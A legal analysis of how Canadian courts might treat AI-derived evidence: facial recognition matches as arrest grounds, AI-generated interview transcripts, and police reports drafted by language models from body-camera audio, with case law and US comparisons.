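The standard for arrest comes from *R. v. Storrey* (1990). The officer must personally believe there are reasonable grounds, and a reasonable person in the officer's position must be able to agree. The Supreme Court has said that "reasonable grounds" requires more than suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities, and it has declined to express the standard as a percentage.

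An 82% chance that the match was correct would presumably give an officer grounds for arrest if the officer could know it, unlike a 20% chance. But the officer cannot know the chance, because nobody can say how likely it was that the robber was in the gallery, and few police forces have measured their false match rate on their own cameras. The formula is more useful for identifying what the officer should have asked before treating a match as grounds for arrest, such as how large the gallery was and whether the program had a threshold.

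Canadian courts already have a method for assessing information that may be wrong. In *R. v. Debot* (1989), the Supreme Court assessed an informer's tip by asking whether the information was compelling, whether the source was credible and whether police had corroborated it before acting. Strength on one point can offset weakness on another. A match from a blurred still is not compelling, and a program with no test results on such images has no record of credibility, so corroboration would have to make up for both.

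### R v T.G.

The closest Canadian precedent is T.G., in which Ontario police mistook a man for his brother. The officers made the comparison themselves, without AI.

As Hill recounts, police had information that the brother, L.G., was not at the target house. Early in the morning a suspicious vehicle arrived nearby, and a man got out with a satchel and walked away from the house. The officers were looking for a Black man, and this man was Black. They had a poor view of him, and they explained the differences in his height, complexion and facial hair by saying that people's appearance changes. They blocked his way, surrounded him and arrested him. He was nervous and gave his own name, which was not L.G.'s, and during the search he admitted to having a gun.

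At trial in 2023, the judge found the arrest lawful. The judge found only one Charter breach, a delay of several hours in letting T.G. speak to a lawyer, and admitted the gun as evidence. T.G. was sentenced to three years for the firearm and eight more months for the drugs.

All three appeal judges thought the arrest was unlawful. Justice Pomerance accepted that the officers honestly believed they had L.G., but she found that belief unreasonable. A vague resemblance, an early hour and a location near the house did not make it probable that the man was L.G., particularly since he was walking away. His panic added little, because people get nervous around police for many reasons. The officers could have asked for identification or looked for L.G.'s tattoo, and at most they had grounds to detain him briefly while they did so.

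The judges disagreed about whether to admit the gun. Justice Pomerance would have admitted it, partly because she thought the officers could lawfully have detained him anyway, which made the arrest less harmful. The majority doubted that the officers had grounds even to detain him, and pointed out that they had gone straight to an arrest and later a strip search. It also worried that admitting the gun would make serious breaches seem normal in firearms cases.

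Because of the dissent, the Crown could appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada without permission, and the court's docket records the Crown's notice of appeal on May 28, 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The Crown is challenging only the exclusion of the evidence, so the ruling that the arrest was unlawful should stand whichever side wins.

### When a mistaken arrest is lawful

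The Alberta case Araya reached the opposite result on a mistaken arrest. Police had reasonable grounds to arrest a man named Lugela, but a constable arrested Araya in a parking lot instead. The police had no grounds against Araya himself before they met him. *Did arrest of wrong man make it unlawful?*, a Legal Issues In Policing podcast episode for officers, adds that the offence was robbery and that Araya had a loaded handgun in his satchel. According to the extract in *Le fait qu'un policier se trompe sur l'identité de la personne arrêtée*, the appeal court asked whether the constable believed that the man was Lugela and whether that belief was objectively reasonable. The mistake did not by itself make the arrest unlawful.

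The Alberta judges relied on *R. v. Whitfield* (2023), an Ontario example of a reasonable mistake. Blue Line's *Misidentification did not render grounds for arrest unreasonable* reports that police with a search warrant were looking for a man named Edwards. On the day of the search, a man left the apartment and got into the vehicle parked underground. Officers arrested him as he tried to drive away and found 49.17 grams of fentanyl. The man was Kadeem Whitfield, and police arrested Edwards later that day at another address in the warrant.

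Whitfield was in the place and using the vehicle that police were investigating, so the officers' belief made sense even without anyone recognising Whitfield's face. T.G. had been dropped off on the street and was leaving, and the case against T.G. depended largely on a resemblance that proved unreliable on closer inspection. A face match usually supplies only a resemblance, so police who have one are in the same position as the officers in T.G. unless they find something more.

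### Four versions of a false match

In a hypothetical case, a camera films a man robbing a phone shop, and a facial recognition program wrongly matches the image to Lavoie, a courier who was across the city at the time. Officers arrest him and find a loaded handgun in his delivery bag. The Crown tenders the gun as evidence. The match was only a lead, and its error doesn't make the gun less reliable as evidence. Whether the court excludes the gun depends on what other grounds the officers had for the arrest.

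If police had only the match, Lavoie's arrest was very probably unlawful. The officers in T.G. had a resemblance plus a time and a place, and that was too little for an arrest. The search of Lavoie was lawful only if his arrest was, so it very probably breached section 8 too, and the gun came directly from that search. A strong match might instead have justified a brief detention under *R. v. Mann* (2004), which lets police detain someone they reasonably suspect of involvement in a particular crime. A few questions about his delivery schedule could have cleared him.

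An analyst compares the still with Lavoie's mugshot for a minute and agrees that they look alike. This adds little support for the arrest, because the program searched the whole gallery for people who look like the robber, so even a false match will usually resemble him. For illustration, if a candidate has a 20% chance of being the robber, the odds are 1 to 4. If the analyst approves 90% of correct candidates but also 60% of wrong ones, approval multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the chance only to about 27%.

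A weak review of a facial recognition match can look like an independent identification when police receive it from someone else. In an April 2026 letter to Maryland officials, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) quoted a bank investigator's memo to a detective about a series of fraudulent withdrawals. An alert service had used facial recognition to suggest Kimberlee Williams as the suspect. The investigator compared arrest photographs with stills from the bank and reported that this "resulted in the identification of Williams". A detective who read only that last part might have thought that someone at the bank had recognised her.

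**The match and independent evidence.** Suppose a witness also noted the last three characters of the robber's number plate, and they fit Lavoie's van. If a fit is twenty times more likely for the robber than for an innocent candidate, the odds that Lavoie is the robber rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%. The arrest is then probably lawful even though Lavoie is innocent, as in Whitfield. If there is no Charter breach, section 24(2) does not apply and the gun is admissible. But the new evidence must be independent of the match. If the match led police to include Lavoie's photograph among those they showed a shop assistant, her picking him out adds much less than the number plate.

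**Ignored differences.** The video shows a robber with a tattoo covering his forearm, and Lavoie has none. If the officers saw this and arrested him anyway, the majority's phrase in T.G., that police had "shut their eyes", would describe them well. The number plate might not make the arrest lawful, because an officer has to consider the facts that point away from guilt as well as those that point towards it. In *Chartier v. Quebec* (1979), a civil case, the Supreme Court found that police had wrongly arrested a man who resembled a suspect in some respects but clearly differed in others. A court would probably treat this kind of breach as more serious than the other three, and be most willing to exclude the gun.

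The outcome is less certain for the gun than for the arrest. If the Supreme Court accepts Justice Pomerance's view in T.G., a future judge could find that police had no grounds to arrest Lavoie but still admit the gun because police came close to having them.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

No reported Canadian ruling seems to deal with an arrest based on a false face match. American police have made several such arrests. In the first widely known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after a facial recognition search using a poor image from a store camera. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest people based solely on facial recognition results, or on a photo line-up that directly follows such a search.

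Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* reports that the ACLU knew of 15 such misidentifications by June 2026. This number can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches American police have run, and some people presumably plead guilty or never learn that software produced their name. The cases do show that requiring human review has not prevented these arrests.

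Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer in one case took full responsibility in his testimony. According to the plaintiff's complaint, the officer said that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration and that there was none. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly implicated in an investigation. A court order separated him from his daughter, and the case cost him $45,000.

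Dillon's lawsuit gives the most detail, though the allegations are his lawyers' and the city opposes adding the latest ones. He lived more than 300 miles from the McDonald's. An officer in the Jacksonville sheriff's office got the 93% result in December 2023. Three days later, a crime analyst in the same office ran the picture through several programs and found nothing. Nobody compared the two results. When the detective, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, Dillon said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell told him, "I'm convinced it's you."

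Plate readers also had no record of Dillon's truck or motorcycle in the county around the date of the incident. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that O'Connell left this out of his warrant application, along with the quality of the probe image and Dillon's denial, and that no reasonable judge would have approved the application if it had included those facts. A Canadian judge would consider the same omissions under the duty of full and frank disclosure. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

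Section 24(2) would not have helped Dillon in Canada, because police found no evidence for a court to exclude. People like him have to sue, and the Supreme Court of Canada recognised a claim for negligent investigation in *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth* (2007), a case brought by an Indigenous man who spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he did not commit. Police had shown witnesses a line-up in which the other eleven men were white. He still lost, because the court thought the police had met the standards of the time.

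### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not in the bank when someone presented the check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports Meredith's view that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

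The judge also refused at this stage to grant Florence police detective Ryan Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Osorio's lawyers say the department's own policy treated a match as only a lead, and that Kilmer did not properly verify Osorio's identity.

Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, which concerns damages, not the exclusion of evidence, and does not settle how much corroboration is enough. Kilmer may also still prove that he had other evidence, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit normally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. The ruling's reasoning applies easily in Canada, though, because an officer must personally believe in the grounds for an arrest and cannot leave that judgment to a program.

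Some American legislatures have gone further than the courts. By the end of 2024, according to CaraComp, 15 states had limited police use of facial recognition, and seven of them barred arrests based solely on a match. Montana and Utah require a warrant. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes special facial recognition warrants. A warrant would involve a judge before the search, but a rule against relying on the match alone is what would have protected Osorio.

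### When the Crown tenders the match itself

A prosecutor with little other evidence may want to tell the jury that a program identified the accused. The Crown would then be tendering the match itself as evidence, and should have to satisfy the test for novel science. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, argued in a court brief that no one can rely on a match as a positive identification. The brief defended an Ohio ruling that suppressed evidence from a warrant based on a Clearview AI match.

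The Crown might instead call the analyst who chose the accused from the list, though *R. v. Leaney* (1989) makes that difficult. The Supreme Court allowed police officers to identify a man in a video because they already knew him, but officers who did not know him had no advantage over the judge. An analyst who has only seen a mugshot has no advantage either, unless the Crown can qualify the analyst as an expert. Jurors can compare the video with the accused themselves, and under *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996) they may convict on that comparison if the video is good enough.

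Courts have long dealt with honest witnesses who identify the wrong person. In *R. v. Layne* (2024), a driver angered by a man shouting joke food orders in a drive-through line shot him in the neck the next day. The Court of Appeal for Ontario said that a mistaken identification is most likely when the witness is identifying a stranger, had a poor view, or went through a flawed identification procedure, or when no independent evidence supports the identification. It upheld Layne's conviction because the victim had spoken to the gunman face to face in daylight, the line-up was fair, and video showed the gunman in the same make and model of vehicle that Layne had driven the night before.

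A face match does badly on most of these points. The program compares strangers by definition. The quality of the probe image takes the place of the witness's view. The procedure includes the gallery, the threshold and how the analyst chose a candidate, and a defence lawyer can challenge any of them. Layne's case also shows why confirmation matters. Eleven months after the shooting, police arrested another man with the gun that fired the shot, and the conviction survived only because the other evidence pointed so strongly to Layne.

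A line-up held after a face search can seem to confirm the match when it does not, because the search picks out the person in the gallery who looks most like the culprit, and a witness may choose him for that reason alone. *Revue des principes généraux relatifs à l'identification d'un accusé* (2025) reproduces an Ontario judge's review of the rules on identification in *R. v. Gonsalves* (2008). Police should show the photographs one at a time, and the officer showing them should not know which is the suspect. An inquiry into the wrongful conviction of Thomas Sophonow recommended at least ten photographs that fit the witness's description. In Dillon's case, the victim had described a man in his sixties, but the other five men in the line-up were between about 44 and 54. Only the restaurant's manager saw the line-up, and he or she had not witnessed the incident.

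The Gonsalves review also explains that flaws in a line-up reduce the weight of the identification but do not by themselves make it inadmissible, unless there is a Charter breach. So an accused who complains only that the police built a line-up around a match will usually have to persuade the trial judge or jury to distrust the identification. The same judge quoted an appeal court's warning that "certainty cannot be equated with reliability", which applies to a program that prints 93% as well as to a confident witness.

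### Reviewers who defer to the program

Police forces usually answer criticism of face matching by saying that a human makes the decision. How much this protects people depends on how accurately humans match faces. David White and colleagues tested this in 2015 using a system that screens Australian passport applications. Students looking for a person in the software's lists of possible matches made errors on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

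Reviewers can also defer to the software. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, calls this habit in policing "cognitive surrender". Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, writes of the "mystique of machine infallibility" and wants the law of evidence to counteract it, because most of the debate over such searches has concerned privacy. An analyst who sees that one face scored 93 and the next scored 71 is no longer comparing the faces independently, and a detective who hears that the analyst agreed with the software has even less reason to check the match.

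The safeguard in the line-up rules also suits face searches. A second analyst could receive the probe image and several candidates in random order, without scores or ranks, and write down the similarities and differences before learning which face the program ranked highest. If two analysts working this way reach the same conclusion, their agreement carries some weight, though it is still a judgement about resemblance. If the reviewer knew the score first, defence counsel should ask in cross-examination how often, if ever, the reviewer has rejected the program's top-ranked candidate.

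## Automated transcripts and model-written police reports

A one-word transcription error can make it look as if police denied a suspect a lawyer. In *United States v. Smith*, a child exploitation case in Michigan, prosecutors gave the court an AI-generated transcript of a police interview. In the transcript, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here," but on the recording he asks, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

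On June 15, 2026, Judge Terrence Berg refused to exclude Smith's statements. As eDiscovery Today reports, no court reporter had checked the transcript, and prosecutors had supplied it only to help the court follow the audio. The judge relied on what he heard in the audio. American police have to stop an interrogation only when a suspect unambiguously asks for a lawyer, and Smith's question did not meet that standard. Smith had also initialled each of his rights on a printed form.

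If police had kept only the transcript, the judge would have had good reason to rule the other way. A program could just as easily turn a demand for a lawyer into a question, and a defence lawyer who read the transcript without playing the recording would miss a real breach.

### The same words under section 10(b)

When a detained person in Canada asks for a lawyer, the police must provide a reasonable chance to consult one and hold off questioning until then. In *R. v. Manninen* (1987), a man arrested for robbing a store said he wanted to see his lawyer, and an officer then asked him where the knife was. The Supreme Court of Canada excluded his answer. Detectives would be making the same mistake if they heard the words in the Smith transcript from a man who had not yet spoken to a lawyer and kept questioning him.

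The word "here" complicates things because the Supreme Court held in *R. v. Sinclair* (2010) that section 10(b) does not entitle a suspect to have a lawyer in the room during questioning. If Smith had already called a lawyer on the day of his arrest, Canadian police could have refused to bring one to the interview. They would have had to offer him another call only if something had changed, such as the charges he faced, or if he seemed not to have understood the first advice.

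The question on the recording is harder to classify. Canadian courts also expect a suspect to ask for a lawyer, and wondering aloud whether he needs one is not quite a request. But in *R. v. Evans* (1991), a man of limited mental capacity told police that he did not understand his rights, and the Supreme Court held that officers cannot simply recite the standard words when there is a clear sign of confusion. Smith's question might be such a sign. A careful detective would tell him that the choice was his and offer him a phone. Telling him that he didn't need a lawyer would steer him away from legal advice and would very probably be a breach.

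If there was a breach, it is easy to link to the statement, because the police got the statement by continuing the interview. Courts generally exclude such statements under the Grant test. The transcript's mistake doesn't affect that analysis, because the breach depends on what Smith said and what the detectives heard. The transcript is only evidence of the conversation, and the recording is much better evidence.

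Software can directly cause a section 10(b) breach if police use it to explain the right to a lawyer. Calgary police recently announced a test of a real-time translation service from Axon, which makes many forces' body cameras, according to rdnewsnow's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026). In *R. v. Vanstaceghem* (1987), a case involving a French speaker, Ontario's appeal court held that police must take reasonable steps to ensure that a person with an evident language difficulty understands this right. If a program garbled the translation and the detainee then confessed, the accused would have a strong argument for a breach, and the breach would have an obvious link to the confession. The officer's honest trust in the program would matter only in the first line of inquiry, where the judge would ask whether anyone had tested it in that language.

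### How speech recognition goes wrong

A traditional speech recognition system has two parts. An acoustic model estimates which words could have produced the sounds, and a language model estimates which of those words are likely to occur together. Newer systems often do both jobs in one neural network. Either way, the system is biased toward likely sentences, so it can turn unclear audio into fluent text with no sign of the uncertainty.

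Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a careful human one and count the words that the program replaced (*S*), dropped (*D*) or added (*I*). They then divide the total by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The measure gives every word equal weight. Smith's question has eight words and the program got one wrong, so the error rate for that sentence is 12.5%. If that were the only mistake in a 6,000-word interview, the rate would be about 0.02%, and a vendor could truthfully call the transcript 99.98% accurate.

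Speech recognition software can transcribe words that nobody said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper model and reported in 2024 that it had invented whole phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of audio segments. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech tends to include long pauses. Frightened suspects also pause, so transcripts of their interviews may be prone to the same errors.

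A program may also transcribe the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong person. To separate speakers, software cuts the audio into short pieces, converts each voice into numbers and groups the pieces that seem alike. It is less reliable when people talk over each other or say only a syllable. If an officer asks two men whether they took the truck and one mutters "yeah", the software has to assign the word to someone. Christopher Schneider, a sociologist at Brandon University in Manitoba, told CTV News that people say "yeah" and "OK" to show that they are listening, and that nobody knows whether a program would treat that as an admission.

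### A test on mock police interviews

Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, tested commercial speech recognition programs from Amazon, Google and Rev. The recordings came from mock interviews in which young men played suspected drug traffickers and tried to avoid incriminating facts. Two speakers had a standard southern English accent and two had a West Yorkshire accent. Harrington took eight short utterances from each speaker and made a second copy of each utterance with moderate background noise, which gave 64 files.

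Google's word error rate was above 30% throughout. Amazon's program did best, with these results:

| Speakers and sound quality | Word error rate | Total errors | Content words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, studio quality | 13.9% | 36 | 6 |
| Southern, with noise | 15.4% | 40 | 5 |
| West Yorkshire, studio quality | 19.2% | 47 | 16 |
| West Yorkshire, with noise | 26.4% | 65 | 29 |

The difference in error rates between the accents was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with four speakers, but the kinds of error differed. The programs mostly dropped words from southern speech, often "um" or "a", and more often replaced words in Yorkshire speech. One program transcribed "haircut" as "airport". Harrington considers replacements more dangerous because false information usually does more damage in a criminal case than missing information.

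Most of the replacements were so odd that a human checker would notice them. Some pronoun errors were very hard to spot, and in a police interview a wrong pronoun can change who is said to have done what. For example, "I might have known them" became "I might have known him", and "Uh can get a bit inebriated" became "You can get a bit inebriated".

Harrington concluded that a good program could produce a first draft for a person to correct. But in earlier research that the study cites, people worked faster by typing the transcript from scratch once the draft's error rate reached about 30%, and they did not notice that the draft was slowing them down until the rate was about 45%. The study also describes a test on a phone recording of five people in a noisy restaurant. Covert recordings often sound more like this than like recordings made in an interview room. Even on the clearer passages,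 the best program matched only 70% of the words on average, and it turned "that would have to be huge" into "that was absolutely huge".

Human transcripts have faults too. English police clerks, who get little training, summarise large parts of an interview, and three of them described the same silence as "no response", "no audible reply" and "defendant remained silent". Transcription programs have improved since 2023, so Harrington's percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the Smith transcript shows that subtle errors still reached a court in 2026. Schmitz (2026) reports in *Appeal tossed over AI-faked transcript* that Nova Scotia's appeal court threw out a self-represented man's appeal in August 2026 after he relied on uncertified, inaccurate AI transcripts of his trial. Opposing counsel had checked the transcripts and found the errors.

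### Which rule applies to a bad recording or a bad transcript

Suppose police have a recording of Danko telling a friend in a car, "I never touched the till."

If police record a conversation with a hidden microphone without a judge's authorisation, they breach section 8 under *Duarte*. The section 24(2) decision on the recording also applies to its transcript, and the transcript's accuracy helps the Crown only on the third line of inquiry. Even if the judge declines to exclude the transcript, the Crown must satisfy every other rule of evidence. In *R. v. Garofoli*, the Supreme Court of Canada described section 24(2) as an exclusionary rule that cannot make inadmissible evidence admissible.

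A lawful wiretap can become unlawful in part, and automatic transcription makes that more likely. In the New Brunswick Court of Appeal's *R. v. Martin* (2010), police had authority to intercept a lawyer's call with a client's wife, but the investigating officer overstepped by listening to it. Police should have sealed the call once they discovered that a lawyer was on the line. Software that transcribes every intercepted call as it arrives produces a searchable copy of the privileged ones before anyone has checked who is speaking.

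This time police had authorisation to record, but the transcription program dropped the word "never". Nobody breached Danko's rights, so he cannot use section 24(2). The recording is the evidence, and the transcript is an aid to understanding it. Ontario's appeal court accepted in *R. v. Rowbotham* (1988) that a judge may give jurors transcripts to help them follow wiretap recordings. Danko's lawyer should ask the judge to correct the transcript or keep it from the jury before anyone reads it. Harrington cites research showing that a transcript strongly influences what listeners believe they hear in a poor recording, so telling jurors to trust their ears after they have read the wrong words may not work.

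A transcript with missing or inaudible parts around the damaging words raises the question of whether a jury has enough context to give those words a meaning. In *R. v. Ferris* (1994), an officer overheard a man on the phone say "I killed David" but did not hear what came before or after. The Supreme Court agreed that the words were inadmissible because nobody could tell what they meant without the rest. In *R. v. Schneider* (2022), the Court admitted an apparent murder admission that the accused's brother had overheard, because there was enough context for a jury to give it a meaning.

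Police made an authorised recording, a program transcribed it, and someone then deleted the audio. Danko can argue that nobody can show the transcript is accurate, which is an issue under the rules on novel science and electronic documents. He can argue separately that losing the recording breached his section 7 right to make full answer and defence.

The second complaint relies on the rule in *La* that the Crown must explain lost evidence. In that case, police had lost a taped interview with a thirteen-year-old runaway who later became the complainant in a sexual assault case. The duty to preserve evidence follows from the duty to disclose it, according to a ruling published by Nova Scotia Courts. Ontario's appeal court has said the Crown can rule out unacceptable negligence by showing that police took reasonable steps to preserve the evidence, given how relevant it seemed at the time, as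 judges-juges.ca reports. When the Crown does explain the loss, the accused must prove more than the material's relevance, an appeal court held in a case about a missing transcript (excerpted in Morton, 2009).

Section 24(2) usually does not provide a remedy for a lost recording, because police did not obtain the transcript by deleting the audio. Danko would apply under section 24(1), and the judge could exclude the transcript if no lesser remedy would make the trial fair. The trial judge in Fox used section 24(1) to exclude the whole recording because Fox could not access its privileged second part. The Supreme Court later upheld exclusion under section 24(2) because of the unlawful listening.

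If Danko had been talking to police instead of a friend, the Crown would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he spoke voluntarily. The Ontario Court of Appeal held in *R. v. Moore-McFarlane* (2001) that an unrecorded interrogation is suspect when police had recording equipment at hand and did not bother to make a reliable record. An AI transcript leaves out tone of voice and may miss a threat.

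### From body camera to written report

Axon's Draft One, the best-known report-drafting software, transcribes body-camera audio and then uses a language model based on OpenAI's technology to rewrite the transcript as a police narrative, with marked gaps where the officer has to add information. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Fortune (2024) reports that Axon tried having a model describe the video as well but decided that the technology was not ready. Because the draft is based only on the audio, it cannot include a smell of alcohol, a clenched fist or a bulge in a jacket unless somebody mentions it aloud.

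The language model can also misinterpret a correct transcript. Police in Heber City, Utah, received a draft report in which an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Anyone would catch that error, but a crime drama might have added a plausible threat to the draft. Officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that the software worked badly in the noisy downtown bar district, where police presumably attend many fights.

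Open Council's *Belleville Police using AI-generated police reports based on bodycam and dashcam recordings* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the police board in Belleville, Ontario, became the first in Canada to approve Axon's Draft One. The force had about 750 dictated reports waiting for its four typists, and Axon offered a free trial until December. The police chief promised an analysis of the results, but the force had not published it by late 2025.

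The RCMP's pilot in British Columbia and Alberta is larger. BC RCMP (2026) counted 380 potential users and about 800 reports in the province between August 2025 and January 2026, and the detachments have kept using the tool while the force analyses the results. Police are interested partly because those in British Columbia have to give prosecutors a transcript of any video they submit, which takes officers a lot of time. By June 2026, RCMP officers were using the software for everything from traffic tickets to serious offences, though not for murder and other major crimes. The RCMP said then that no report from the pilot had reached court.

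Early feedback in British Columbia suggests that officers save time on every shift. Ian Adams and colleagues found no time saving in a 2024 randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Angela Lee, a law professor at the University of Alberta, told rdnewsnow that an officer might save thirty minutes of writing and then need twenty to check the draft.

Nardi reports that the RCMP relies on three safeguards. The software inserts obvious errors that the officer must remove, the officer must change at least 10% of the draft, and the officer must confirm that the report is accurate. An officer who catches the obvious errors could still miss a subtle one, such as "him" where a witness said "them", and can change a tenth of the draft by rephrasing sentences without checking their content. The only real test is to compare the draft with the recording, which takes most of the time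 that the software is supposed to save.

### What a police report does in a criminal case

The Crown seldom tenders a police report to prove what happened, because a report used that way is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of its contents. The officer can usually testify instead. So if Danko's lawyer asks the court to exclude an AI-drafted report under section 24(2), there is often no tendered evidence to exclude.

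Prosecutors also read the police report when deciding on charges and bail. Calgary defence lawyer Jillian Williamson told rdnewsnow that it is the main thing they read before taking a position on bail. At a bail hearing, a justice may rely on any evidence that seems credible or trustworthy, so the report's wording can help keep someone in jail long before anyone compares it with the video.

At trial, the officer may use the report to refresh his memory. In the leading case, *R. v. Fliss* (2002), a murder suspect confessed to an undercover officer, but the authorisation for the recording turned out to be invalid and the trial judge excluded the recording. The officer then testified with a transcript of it in front of him. The Supreme Court accepted that a witness may use almost anything to revive a memory, even inadmissible material, because the evidence is the memory and not the document.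 But the Court held that the officer was wrong to recite details he could not have remembered. It upheld the conviction because the remaining evidence was strong.

An officer may use an AI-drafted report to refresh his memory, but if he just repeats the model's sentences, he is doing what the Court criticised in *Fliss*. Defence counsel can ask him to put the report down and describe the event in his own words.

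If the officer remembers nothing, the Crown may try to tender the report as a record of what he once knew. Courts allow this only if the record was made reliably while the memory was fresh, the witness can vouch that it was accurate at the time, and the Crown produces the original where possible. A model's draft fits these conditions poorly because it is based on audio rather than the officer's memory, so he can vouch only that he agreed with it.

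The defence can also cross-examine the officer on differences between the report and his testimony. The officer may reply that the software wrote the sentence in question, but that answer is awkward because he signed a statement that the report was accurate. The RCMP says its reports will carry a notice that AI produced them, but the notice does not identify the sentences the officer wrote, and Draft One does not track them. Williamson expects defence lawyers' questions about who wrote what to slow trials.

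### A false sentence in a warrant application

An AI-drafted report is most likely to raise a section 24(2) issue when someone copies it into a warrant application. Suppose a neighbour tells an officer on camera that a man named Hale "used to keep guns" in his garage. In the AI's draft, this becomes "keeps guns", and the officer signs the report. A detective copies the sentence into an application, a judge grants the warrant, and police find an illegal rifle.

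The false sentence alone does not breach Hale's rights. At the voir dire, the judge corrects the application to match the recording and asks whether the rest could still support the warrant. If the detective also had a recent photograph of the garage with the rifle in it, the search was lawful and section 24(2) does not apply. If the application rested on the neighbour's information about guns Hale used to own, it probably could not justify a search. In that case, police breached section 8 by searching his garage without a valid warrant, and they found the rifle through that search.

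The judge then applies the Grant test to the rifle. The detective may have acted reasonably in trusting a colleague's signed report. But the colleague had confirmed that a sentence was accurate when he could have checked it by playing ten seconds of audio. If the force knew the software made this kind of mistake and had no rule about checking quotations before swearing to them, its carelessness makes the breach more serious. As with a gun found through a poor face match, the third line still favours the Crown.

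Hale first has to discover the problem. A defence lawyer has no automatic right to question the officer who swore a warrant application. In *R. v. Lising*, a wiretap case, the Supreme Court of Canada kept the rule that the accused needs permission and must show that the questions are likely to produce something useful to the judge's review. A recording in which the neighbour says something different from the application should be enough, but a vague complaint about AI would probably fail.

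### Drafts that nobody kept

Axon designed Draft One so that the model's original text disappears. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, quotes an Axon representative as saying that once an officer finishes with the draft and closes the browser tab, "it's gone". Another Axon employee compared this to an officer using a word processor, who does not have to save every version. The EFF replies that an officer using a word processor is writing down their own thoughts, while Draft One gives them an account they did not write, to accept or change.

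A Canadian court would have to decide whether the software's draft was relevant information that police had a duty to keep. The draft is relevant because it would show whether a disputed detail came from the officer or the software. The Crown can argue that no one ever stored the draft and that police have no general duty to create evidence for the defence, but the draft did exist, and the officer read it.

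The Crown has a better argument about the harm, because if police kept the body-camera recording, the defence can compare it with the final report and find most mistakes without seeing the draft. The missing draft matters more when the dispute is about something the camera did not pick up, such as whether Danko reached towards his waistband. If the model's draft contained no such movement, the officer added it, perhaps because he saw it or perhaps because he needed a justification. If the draft did contain it, the software made it up and the officer adopted it.

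Whether the loss amounts to unacceptable negligence depends partly on what police knew. In *R. v. Buyck*, an officer did not save a car video of a conversation that he regarded as "an apology and a confession". The Yukon Court of Appeal noted that the detachment recorded over such videos after thirty days unless someone needed them, and that the officer had not seen a significant connection with the earlier incident. A court may be less forgiving of a police force that buys a tool designed to discard every draft, since the force has made a policy choice rather than overlooked one video.

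Even then, according to O'Connell (2017) in *The Crown's Duty to Preserve Evidence*, a stay of proceedings is appropriate only in the rare case where the loss makes a fair trial impossible. Deliberately destroying evidence to avoid disclosure can be an abuse of process, as can gross carelessness in some cases. For a deleted draft, a judge acting under section 24(1) would more likely allow wider cross-examination, stop the officer from using the report as a memory aid or tell the jury about the missing draft. Section 24(2) remains unavailable in most cases, because the police did not obtain the Crown's evidence, such as a rifle or confession, by deleting a draft.

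### An officer's own notes

Lee and other critics also worry that if an officer reads a fluent account before writing down what he recalls, his memory may shift towards that account without his noticing. The Alberta firm Wyman & Williamson therefore suggests that defence lawyers ask when the software produced the report and when the officer wrote his notes.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar risk in *Wood v. Schaeffer* (2013), which arose after Ontario police officers shot and killed two men in separate incidents. The officers involved were told not to write their notes until they had spoken to a lawyer. In one case, they wrote a first version for the lawyer and prepared the official notes after he had reviewed it. The majority held that the province's rules did not allow officers to consult a lawyer before writing their notes, and that officers have a duty to make accurate, detailed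 and comprehensive notes as soon as practicable after an investigation. It was concerned that notes shaped by someone else would not be, or would not appear to be, an officer's independent account.

A model that drafts the account before the officer has written anything plays a role similar to the lawyer's in *Wood*. But *Wood* interpreted police regulations and did not create a Charter right to independent notes. An accused who shows that an officer wrote nothing before reading the AI draft has good material for cross-examination, and perhaps for arguing that the testimony deserves little weight. A remedy under section 24(1) would require proof that the trial itself had become unfair. Section 24(2) would apply only if the officer's evidence was linked to some other Charter breach.

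The RCMP's *Operational Manual* requires officers to finish their notes before watching their body-camera footage, and to mark anything they add afterwards. It has no such rule for AI drafts, though the force has said that the reports do not replace officers' notes. Applying the video rule to AI drafts would preserve an independent record with little added burden.

Officers' independent notes are sometimes poor. The inquiry into the 2020 mass killing in Nova Scotia found that RCMP officers' notes were often incomplete, illegible or missing. Beeby's *Take note* mentions three officers who had investigated an earlier assault complaint against the killer, only one of whom could find any notes. A report based on a recording would have been better than nothing, which is a reason to keep the recording and draft reports from it, but it does not justify skipping the notes.

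### Rules on labelling and keeping drafts

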